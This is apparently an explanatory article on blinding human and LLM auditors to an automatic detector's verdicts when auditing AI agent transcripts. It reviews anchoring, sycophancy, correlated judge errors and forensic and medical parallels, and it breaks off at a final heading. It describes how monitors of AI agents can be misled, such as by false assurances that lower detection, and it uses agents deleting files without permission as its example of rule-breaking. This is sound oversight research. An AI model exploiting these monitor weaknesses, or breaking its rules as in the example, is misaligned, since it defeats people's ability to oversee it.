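# Blinding auditors to upstream results in multi-stage LLM audit pipelines

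## What the auditors are kept from seeing, and why

In a multi-stage audit of a large language model (LLM), an automatic stage scans every output for bad ones, and a small group of judges examines some of the outputs more carefully. Developers and outside evaluators divide the work this way because nobody can read everything a deployed model writes. Blinding means withholding the automatic stage's conclusions from the judges until they have recorded their own.

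Suppose a company runs AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. It has 10,000 transcripts, each recording what one agent read, wrote and did, and it wants to know how often the agents broke their rules, for example by deleting files without permission. A detector reads every transcript and flags 400 for rule-breaking. Auditors then judge a sample.

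The detector is any program or language model that labels or scores each case before the auditors see it. Its verdict is any conclusion it passes on, whether a flag, a score, a category of offence, a written rationale or a highlighted passage. The evidence is the material a judgement should rest on (the transcript, the rules the agent worked under and the logs of its tool calls), without anyone's conclusions about it. Auditors can be people or models. Both blind and informed auditors see the evidence, but only informed auditors see the verdict.

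The organisers prepare a case pack for the blind auditors, which is the set of cases with everything that reveals the verdict removed. They also set up an information barrier, the rules and technical limits that stop the verdict from reaching those auditors. A leak is any way a blind auditor can learn or infer the verdict other than by judging the evidence, such as seeing a file name that ends in "flagged".

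### Anchoring

Auditors are kept from seeing upstream results to avoid anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a value or conclusion seen beforehand. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. The number influenced the estimates even though subjects had watched it come from a wheel, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

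A detector's flag is more informative than a random number, so an auditor who leans towards a good detector's verdict may well be right more often. But the auditor's agreement then becomes weaker evidence that the detector is right. An auditor who copied every verdict would agree with the detector on every transcript, even if the detector were worthless. Real auditors copy only in part, but to that extent their agreement measures their deference. LLM auditors can also be influenced in this way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that metadata containing a random prior score lowered the ratings given by seven of eight models.

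Other fields faced this problem long before LLM audits. Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner verify the first one's conclusion, such as whether two bullets came from the same gun. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that when the second examiner knows the first one's decision, verification tends to reinforce errors and "falsely suggests corroboration". They want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification, but add that the effectiveness of blind verification still needs research.

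Studies of diagnostic tests in medicine face the same problem. They compare a test's results with a reference standard, the best available judgement of who is ill. In an audit, the detector is the test and the auditors supply the reference standard. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes diagnostic review bias, in which a positive test result leads the people reading the reference scans to search them harder for disease. It also describes incorporation bias, in which the test becomes part of the reference standard, typically because a clinician used the test to reach the judgement that serves as the standard. The test then looks more accurate than it is. An auditor who sees the detector's flags can introduce both biases at once, by searching flagged transcripts harder than the others and by treating the flag itself as evidence for a guilty verdict.

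### Sycophancy and shared errors

Sycophancy is one of two other common explanations for suspicious agreement. It is a language model's tendency to go along too readily with what its user seems to want or believe. At first glance, a detector's verdict should not trigger it, because the detector is not the user.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models adopted false claims from sources other than the user too, and an apparently credible outside source swayed them far more often than the user's belief did. Answers returned by a lookup tool were among the most persuasive. Telling the models that only an independent grader, and never the user, would see their answer made little difference.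 A detector's verdict usually reaches an LLM auditor in the same form, as the output of a tool with an implied track record, so there is good reason to expect the auditor to defer to it.

The organisers could reduce deference to some extent by choosing a different auditor. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, and adopted suggestions from credible sources 27% of the time, against 98%. But for half of the questions in that comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion pointed to the right one, so Opus 5 was also rejecting corrections it should have accepted. This is a problem for an auditor, which has to revise its judgement when the logs contradict the transcript. Withholding the verdict avoids this trade-off between resisting wrong suggestions and accepting right ones.

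Blinding does not prevent shared errors. If the detector and an LLM auditor would each misread the same transcript on their own, they will agree on the wrong answer however good the barrier is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often LLM judges, models that grade other models' outputs, make the same errors. Three frontier judges from three providers were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

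The cost of that correlation has a simple approximation. If *n* judges have errors with average correlation *ρ*, they carry about as much statistical information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For the three frontier judges this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A detector and one blind auditor with the same correlation would count as roughly 1.3 independent opinions, rather than two.

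The usual explanation is that the models learned from similar data in similar ways, but Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that correlation is substantially higher between models from the same developer or on the same base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. Yet using an auditor from a different provider would hardly have helped among the frontier judges, whose average error correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with "decision models", another kind of automatic judge, and finds that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

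Pairing a frontier judge with a smaller open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### Two reasons to run an audit

Whether seeing the verdict does harm depends on what the audit is for. The company with the 10,000 transcripts might want to measure its detector's precision (the share of flagged transcripts in which an agent really broke a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking transcripts that the detector flagged). Both are calculated from the auditors' judgements, so neither is much use if the detector's verdicts sway those judgements.

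Or the company might want the best final decision on each case, such as whether to suspend an agent or report an incident to a customer. It then doesn't need to prove that the auditor and the detector reached their conclusions separately. Permanently hiding the verdict from the auditors could throw away useful information, particularly if they are noisy. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that in research on human raters, seeing earlier scores sometimes improves calibration.

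Forensic science makes a similar distinction. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a US policy document, separates an analytic phase, in which examiners compare specific items, from an evaluative phase, in which they help police and lawyers put the findings in context. A witness statement may be appropriate in the evaluative phase but not in the analytic phase, where a fingerprint examiner should draw conclusions from fingerprints.

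A team can mistakenly mix the two purposes. If it shows auditors the verdict to get better decisions, then publishes their rate of agreement as the detector's precision, anchoring may have inflated that number. Medical reviewers guard against a related confusion by fixing the question early. When using QUADAS-3, a tool for assessing the quality of diagnostic accuracy studies (University of Bristol), reviewers state their question and define the ideal trial for answering it before they assess any estimate for bias.

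### The verdict goes, the evidence stays

Blinding removes upstream conclusions but should never remove the material an auditor needs to reach its own. The two are not always easy to tell apart in a messy log file.

The National Commission on Forensic Science's test for task-relevant information also works well for audit pipelines. Let P be the proposition that the agent broke the rule, NP the proposition that it did not, and E the features of the evidence. Information is task-relevant if it can help the examiner assess p(E|P) or p(E|NP), the probability of the evidence if the agent did or did not break the rule. The agent's list of permissions passes, because the significance of a deleted file depends on whether the agent was allowed to delete it. The detector's score of 0.97 fails because it does not help anyone interpret the transcript, though it may be an excellent reason to believe P,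 just as a suspect's confession may be an excellent reason to believe that a fingerprint is his. The commission also keeps context that an examiner needs to interpret the evidence, such as the curvature of the surface that held a print. On the same principle, a highlighted passage stays in the transcript without its highlighting.

Withholding too much from auditors can do more damage than the anchoring that blinding is meant to prevent. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three LLM judges 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between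 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not answer the question. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge could also see the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range per square foot. Similarly, an auditor who reads that an agent deleted a file can't tell whether the deletion was allowed without seeing what the agent had permission to delete.

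The auditor may not need the whole source, which would help when transcripts are long. On another benchmark, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge still found 98% of the errors it could find with the full source, with somewhat more false alarms. But if the detector selects the excerpt, its selection can reveal its judgment to the auditor.

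Kumar and colleagues call a judge "blind" if it lacks the source and "informed" if it has it, which can mislead anyone who moves between the two literatures. A blind auditor of the company's transcripts sees all the evidence but no earlier verdict. The near-chance scores of Kumar and colleagues' blind judges are therefore a reason to give auditors the evidence, but not a reason to show them earlier verdicts.

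### Other things an auditor may not know

Several other kinds of blinding can sit alongside the barrier around the verdict, and an audit can have any of them without the rest.

Auditors may be blinded to the true answer. Some audits include cases whose status the organisers already know, perhaps because they planted the violation, and auditors who have seen the answers cannot be tested fairly on those cases. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a medical reporting guideline, recommends that studies comparing human readers with an AI system state separately whether the readers were blind to the AI results and whether they were blind to the reference standard.

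Whether to give an LLM auditor a known correct answer is a separate choice, and the results are mixed. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618 because the judge wrongly flagged many more correct sentences. They suspect it was treating anything missing from the reference as unsupported. In an exploratory run on questions with a single right answer, the judge scored higher with the reference alone (0.919) than with the source material (0.852).

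Auditors may also be blind to identity, meaning which model or company produced the transcript. Names affect LLM auditors a good deal. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with an identical text dropped from 95% to 15% when the attribution changed. Auditors may be blind to the study's hypothesis as well. People who know that the company hopes its new detector will beat the old one may favor the new one even without seeing a flag.

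"Double-blind" is not much help in describing how auditors are blinded, because it gives the number of blinded parties but not what was hidden from them. Guidelines for reporting clinical trials now advise against the term for that reason. A description another auditor could use would be more like "two LLM auditors, blind to the detector's flag, score and rationale, who knew which model had produced each transcript".

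## How far a visible verdict moves an LLM auditor

Most experiments on anchoring in LLM auditors give a model the same case twice, once with someone else's conclusion and once without. The resulting shift ranges from zero to tens of percentage points, and a few models move away from the conclusion they were shown. The shift measured on one pipeline is therefore weak evidence of the shift to expect on another.

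### Prior scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. There were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. The baseline prompt included only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second prompt added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99 but presented as a genuine earlier evaluation.

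Each model judged each text 100 times under each prompt at each of four temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third prompt with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
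| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two of them only just. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable effect. Model size predicts resistance poorly, since the smallest Llama model shifted, the two larger ones hardly did, and the two judges with the largest shifts were both commercial models. The average shift also varied by task, from only −0.05 for code review to between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three types.

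The prior scores were always below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a flattering score would raise ratings. The third prompt also changed more than the score, so the shift has to be attributed to the whole block of metadata. The 185,271 calls measure precisely how these models treat these 20 texts, but they are much weaker evidence about other texts.

### Wrong labels

Detectors in audits often pass on a label rather than a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this setup with 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an earlier classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then judged the items again.

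The classifier mislabeled 222 items. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when the prompt contained no metadata, and 11.3% when it included the classifier's wrong label. When the prompt mentioned only that the item was a revision, the rate was 23.0%, almost the same as with no metadata.

The researchers planted a wrong label on the other 219 items, which the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these items fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 items it had judged correctly without a label, or about 10%.

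In the same data, blinding left most of the false agreement in place. On the 222 items that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label 65.8% of the time when it couldn't see the classifier's label and 81.5% of the time when it could. Hiding the label therefore removed about 16 percentage points of false agreement. These items were probably harder than average, since one model had already mislabeled them.

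### Code that a tool has already judged

The closest match to a detector's flag comes from software security research. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. They told the models that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, whether or not that was true.

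When code was labeled VULNERABLE instead of SAFE, Llama 3.3 found 41 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 points more. Their false positive rates also rose, by 45 and 32 points respectively, so the label made them flag more code without making them better at distinguishing vulnerable code from harmless code. Precision stayed close to 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve on an evenly split set.

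This can distort an audit considerably. Let *p* be the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, *R* the share of bad cases the auditor recognises, and *F* the share of harmless cases it wrongly condemns. The auditor then confirms a share of the flags equal to

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

The figures from Shahriar and colleagues imply that the VULNERABLE label raised *R* by about 16 points and *F* by about 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with no label. The confirmed share would therefore rise by 16 to 20 points whatever the value of *p*. If the company's auditor reacted the same way to its 400 flagged transcripts, it would confirm roughly 65 to 80 more of them, and the detector would look more precise without having improved.

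Not every model followed the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved by only 4 points. GPT 5.2 called functions vulnerable 9 points less often under the VULNERABLE label than under the SAFE one, and showed no significant shift when the prompt only mentioned whether the code had passed its pre-merge checks. Mistral Small 3 moved 9 points against the explicit label but 22 points in the direction suggested by the softer wording. An auditor that reacts against the detector is no more useful for measuring precision than one that defers to it, because it understates the precision of a good detector.

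Detectors often pass on reasons as well as labels. Liu and Gao (2026) studied these reasons in *Trusting the Tool*, using a program that writes notes on a function, such as whether the code checks a value before using it. They falsified some notes to say that a missing check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, they compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations.

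False assurances caused the drops in accuracy. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances. In a replication on seven new models, four lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, which it then finds, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. Deepseek-chat's answers fit this account. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually spot a false assurance but seldom tried. True notes raised the auditors' accuracy by only about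 2 points, with an interval that included zero, so showing them the notes carried a real risk for little gain.

### Which way auditors lean

Hiding only all-clears may not be enough, because in an experiment on harmful content, flags swayed models more than all-clears did. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models judge whether an item was unsafe, then judge it again after reading the opinions of six simulated peers. When the peers disagreed with a model, it switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" 17% of the time.

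This may be because an auditor can test a claim about a missing check against the code but has nothing to look up when a peer calls a question offensive. The models and tasks also differ in other ways, so this is a guess. An auditor that defers to flags will confirm false ones, which inflates the detector's measured precision. Measured recall is inflated when the auditor defers to all-clears, because it then misses the same violations as the detector. Unless the organisers know which way their auditor leans, they have to hide both verdicts by making flagged and unflagged cases look the same.

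### Adding more auditors

Adding auditors does not solve the problem if all of them see the same verdict. When the models in Hu and Qu's experiment worked alone, they wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items on average, and a majority vote cut this to 21.6%. After six peers had asserted the wrong label, the average rose to 87.5% and the majority vote wrongly flagged every harmless item. A majority vote corrects errors that only a minority of the panel makes, but when most members are wrong about the same item, the vote makes their error the panel's verdict.

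Some of that rise came from the procedure, since asking again with six peers who all abstained raised the average from 36.4% to 56.5%. Six unanimous peers also exert more pressure than one detector usually would. In a related test, a single dissenting peer made models abandon a correct "safe" verdict more often, by about 12 percentage points. One of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, moved little in either direction.

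Simulated peers that are always wrong are a harsh test. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) also tested real peers. Seven multimodal models chose the better of two answers to a question about a picture after seeing another judge's independent statement about a disputed detail. On the larger of two datasets, when the real peer's statement was mistaken, it overturned 23.6% of verdicts that had been correct. Correct statements repaired other verdicts, and overall accuracy rose by about 1 point, with an interval from −0.7 to +2.8. Sharing of this kind might therefore be harmless when the aim is good decisions rather than measurement.

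Shu also showed a judge its own earlier statement as if a peer had written it. The share of correct verdicts that the judge abandoned changed by less than 0.2 points, so hiding who wrote a verdict is unlikely to substitute for hiding the verdict.

A panel's mean rating can hide these effects, because judges may shift in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some judges rated an identical answer higher when they saw what other agents had written, and others rated it lower.

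A visible verdict can influence an auditor even when it concerns a different case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that the recorded outcomes of other cases influence a model's decision on a new one, and that the facts of those cases push the decision in the opposite direction. It also cites work by Temkit in which the positive or negative slant of earlier conversation turns shifted later judgements in 12 models, mostly on items the models were unsure about, where an audit most needs an independent opinion.

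### Confirming another model's findings

In many pipelines, a second model confirms or rejects what the first one found. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, ran a small pilot of this design on three artifacts: a piece of code, a document and a presentation script. A Worker listed the errors in each. A Verifier saw the Worker's findings and reasoning, and confirmed or rejected each finding. A Director then made the final decision on the confirmed findings. All three roles used Claude Opus 4.6.

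The Verifier confirmed all 15 findings, and the Director accepted all 15. Many of them were probably wrong. Song had planted five errors in each artifact, 15 in total, and the pipeline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.329 both before and after the two checks. That score means about five findings matched planted errors. Some of the other ten may have been real errors that nobody had planted, or matches that the automatic scoring missed.

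Song attributes this to sycophancy and contrasts it with a layered design in which the analysts could not see one another's conclusions. The pilot can't establish the cause because it had no blind verifier. Another copy of the same model might have reported the same 15 findings without seeing them first. The sample is also small. Even if the findings were independent, a verifier that rejects 18% of findings would confirm 15 in a row about one time in 20.

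A larger experiment comes closer to making the missing comparison. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 artifacts containing 150 planted errors under four conditions. The table gives average F1 scores as percentages and *p*-values for comparisons with the fresh session.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 28.6 | – |
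| Single self-review | The conversation that produced the artifact | 27.1 | 0.26 |
| Subagent review | The artifact and the original request | 23.8 | 0.057 |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7 | 0.004 |

These are corrected results. The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song then re-examined the records and found that 92% of the finding descriptions from one run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them and excluded the run. All three differences would have been significant with that run included, but only the advantage over a second self-review holds without it. Song also withdrew the claim that the ranking was the same in all three runs, since the fresh session came first only in run 1 and was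 level with the second self-review in run 3.

The comparison that holds up is also the closest to a test of blinding, because only the second self-review let the reviewer see an earlier review. But that reviewer also saw the whole production conversation and worked in Korean, while the fresh sessions worked in English. Comparing the two kinds of self-review avoids both problems, because they shared a conversation and a language. The second review scored lower, but the difference in the first run could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.11). Song's data therefore suggest, but do not prove, that a visible earlier review does harm.

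Starting a new session also doesn't remove the reviewer's own blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes context independence, where the reviewer can't see the conversation that produced the work, from model independence, where the reviewer is a different model. Song's fresh sessions had only context independence.

### What happens inside the model

Nobody has yet explained how a verdict changes an LLM auditor's judgement. To investigate, Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible score for one piece of creative writing. With no metadata, the model gave a probability of 0.926 to a score beginning with 5 and 0.074 to one beginning with 4. With a prior score in the prompt, nearly all the probability moved to scores beginning with 4. The result was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the presence of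 a score seemed to matter more than its size.

If that were generally true, rounding or blurring a detector's score before passing it on would be pointless. But the researchers had picked this text because it showed a strong effect. When they probed three Llama models in the same way, only the smallest partly reproduced the pattern, and the other two barely reacted. They also had no comparison prompt containing an irrelevant number, so they can't tell whether the model was responding to the prior score, the attempt number or the layout. The pattern did not hold for GPT-4.1 on every text either. On a summary they used to test remedies, each additional point of prior score raised the model's rating by about 0.27.

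*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which is less closely related to auditing, found that hints anchored models on 22% to 61% of questions. It used causal tracing, which looks for the internal activations that an answer depends on, and located the effect in the models' early layers.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, older models on variations of the United Nations question. Higher anchors usually raised the models' estimates, typically by about 7 points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment. Valencia-Clavijo also calculated how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer, but the results often did not match the models' behaviour. In one model, a higher anchor frequently raised the estimate while the anchor's measured contribution fell. Such calculations describe how an output depends on the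 parts of a prompt, but do not show how the model computes that output.

### Warnings, reasoning and separate checks

The simplest alternative to removing a verdict is to tell the auditor to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, and separately told it to reason step by step through the scoring criteria. Neither helped with numerical scores. On the one summary they tested, the prior score lowered the rating by 0.43 under the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with the instruction to ignore it, and by 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

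The warning worked better on the compliance items. Under the ordinary prompt, a planted wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points. With the warning, the estimated drop was zero (interval −5.0 to +4.6), and the model switched to the planted label on 7 of 163 items it had judged correctly, compared with 17 of 167 under the ordinary prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, the drop was 5.5 points, not clearly different from the drop under the ordinary prompt.

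Even there, the warning removed only part of the label's effect. On items the classifier had got wrong, the warned model corrected 29.7% when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the wrong label, a drop of about a quarter.

A warning can also make a model discard good information along with bad. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges documents and an incomplete record of whether they were up to date. Some judges relied on the record and missed problems that they had caught from the text alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of those problems, and Claude apparently did too. But the false alarms that the record had prevented also returned. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing the two case by case.

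Prompt remedies are also easy to overrate, because a team can try many wordings and keep one that scores best by chance. Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting their notes. The best one presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same wording raised accuracy from 38% to 45%, a gain that could be due to chance.

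Taking the checking out of the audit prompt worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call audited the function with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The method also requires notes that can be checked against the code, such as a comment about line 12, so it can't help with a bare score of 0.97.

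## How far a visible verdict moves a human auditor

People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestion when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. They first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Most of the controlled experiments on people come from fields other than LLM auditing, but two recent studies involve similar work.

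### Labels suggested by a language model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a visible verdict changes a model's accuracy score. They hired crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, presented as "suggested tags", as "suggested tags from AI", or as options already highlighted on the screen.

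When workers had not seen GPT-4's labels, their majority vote agreed with 40% of them. When workers had seen the labels, the majority agreed with 81–87%, depending on the presentation. If GPT-4 were a detector graded against the majority vote, its measured precision would have doubled without any change to the detector. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the workers had seen Llama's labels.

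The unaided labels aren't a perfect standard either. Crowdworkers agreed with one another only poorly to moderately on this task, and someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, so part of the rise may come from suggestions that reminded people of labels they had missed. For example, unaided majorities applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while majorities that saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. The experiment can't show which number is closer to the truth, and an organiser who had only the assisted labels wouldn't know about the discrepancy.

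The organiser would not have noticed the influence of the suggestions from the usual signs of careful work. Workers who saw suggestions spent longer on each excerpt (66 to 79 seconds, against 54), though they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident and failed comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group. They also agreed with one another more, which can make auditors look reliable even when they agree only because they saw the same verdict. Five workers unanimously endorsed 38% of GPT-4's labels when the labels were already highlighted, compared with 8% in the unaided group.

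### A detector in a student audit

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline much like the company's. They asked 71 students from one university course to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes unaided and 12 minutes with three AI agents, in an order that varied between students. One agent suggested attacks, another, called the Detector, flagged failures in the finished conversation, and a third drafted the report.

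The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 turns in the assisted sessions. The students recorded the same failure category as the Detector on 264 of those turns (96%) and the same severity rating on 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. One student admitted that they didn't "spend much time actually thinking about it". Others thought the Detector flagged too much.

The study can't show whether this reflects strong anchoring, because nobody judged the same conversations without seeing the Detector's verdict. Students who hadn't seen the verdict might have chosen the same category on many of the 264 turns, particularly since there were only eight categories. The unaided sessions can't serve as the comparison, because the students ran different attacks in them. They rated 43% of assisted turns as high or critical in severity, against 14% of unaided ones. The suggested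 attacks may have provoked worse failures, or the Detector's ratings may have pulled the students' ratings up. Park and colleagues propose having experts rejudge the conversations without knowing which condition each came from, which would separate these two explanations.

A matching category may not have meant that the students agreed with the Detector. They counted only 51 of the 310 assisted turns as successful attacks, although the Detector had found failures in 275. They may have left the Detector's category in the record without believing it, or counted an attack as successful only if it produced the failure they were aiming for. The Detector's precision would be 96% if matching categories were treated as confirmations, but at most 19% if the students' judgements of success were used instead.

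### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Some experiments with radiologists control whether the suggestion is right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that an AI system would help them read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggested categories were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

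| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate the harm a wrong verdict does relative to no verdict, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones and so include any help the right ones gave. The AI system was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures to ordinary practice.

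*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how a real commercial tool affected ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again with the tool six weeks later. On cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

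False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. This is odd, since a false mark ought to make a reader more suspicious. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram whose marks scored only 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked it when unaided, but only two did so with the tool.

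No group read the cases twice without the tool, so familiarity could explain some of the change. The tool was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, because the researchers deliberately included many of its errors. But eye-tracking supports the idea that the readers searched less when the tool found nothing. They made slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers it had missed (0.44, down from 0.47). Liu and Gao suggested the same mechanism for LLM auditors, which also did worse with false assurances than with false alarms.

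If the company's human auditors reacted like these readers, telling them which transcripts were unflagged would inflate the detector's measured recall.

### Examiners who know a colleague's conclusion

A forensic examiner who verifies a colleague's work has a job closer to an auditor's, because the examiner must confirm or reject an existing conclusion. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint experts the same six pairs of prints. Fifteen experts saw only the prints. Twelve also received a worksheet with the conclusions of a trained examiner. The other 16 received a worksheet and an official report that supposedly came from an internationally known expert working on a real case.

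The conclusions influenced the experts, mostly by making them more reluctant to declare that two prints came from the same person. Experts who saw the conclusions made 4 errors, while medical students who went through the same procedure made 46, though the study had twice as many students as experts. In an audit, similar caution would make the detector look less precise than it is.

Examiners may be more guarded in an experiment than at work. Earlier research by Itiel Dror and colleagues, described in *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006), found that misleading context could lead fingerprint examiners to inconsistent decisions. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* compared blind and non-blind review of firearms examiners' conclusions about the strength of evidence in real cases. The odds that the two examiners disagreed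 were about five times larger under blind review. For illustration, if non-blind reviewers disagreed with 5% of conclusions, blind reviewers would disagree with about 21%.

The greater disagreement under blind review suggests that much of the agreement in non-blind review came from knowing the first answer, though it doesn't prove that the blind reviewers were more accurate. Scientific American reported a Rhode Island case in which examiners concluded that one gun had fired two cartridge cases, although visible differences in the marks should have ruled that out. Non-blind verification compounded the mistake, which an outside expert eventually discovered. Remedies meant to prevent this include sequential unmasking, which releases information to an examiner in stages, and case managers, who control what each examiner receives.

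### A review comment that helped

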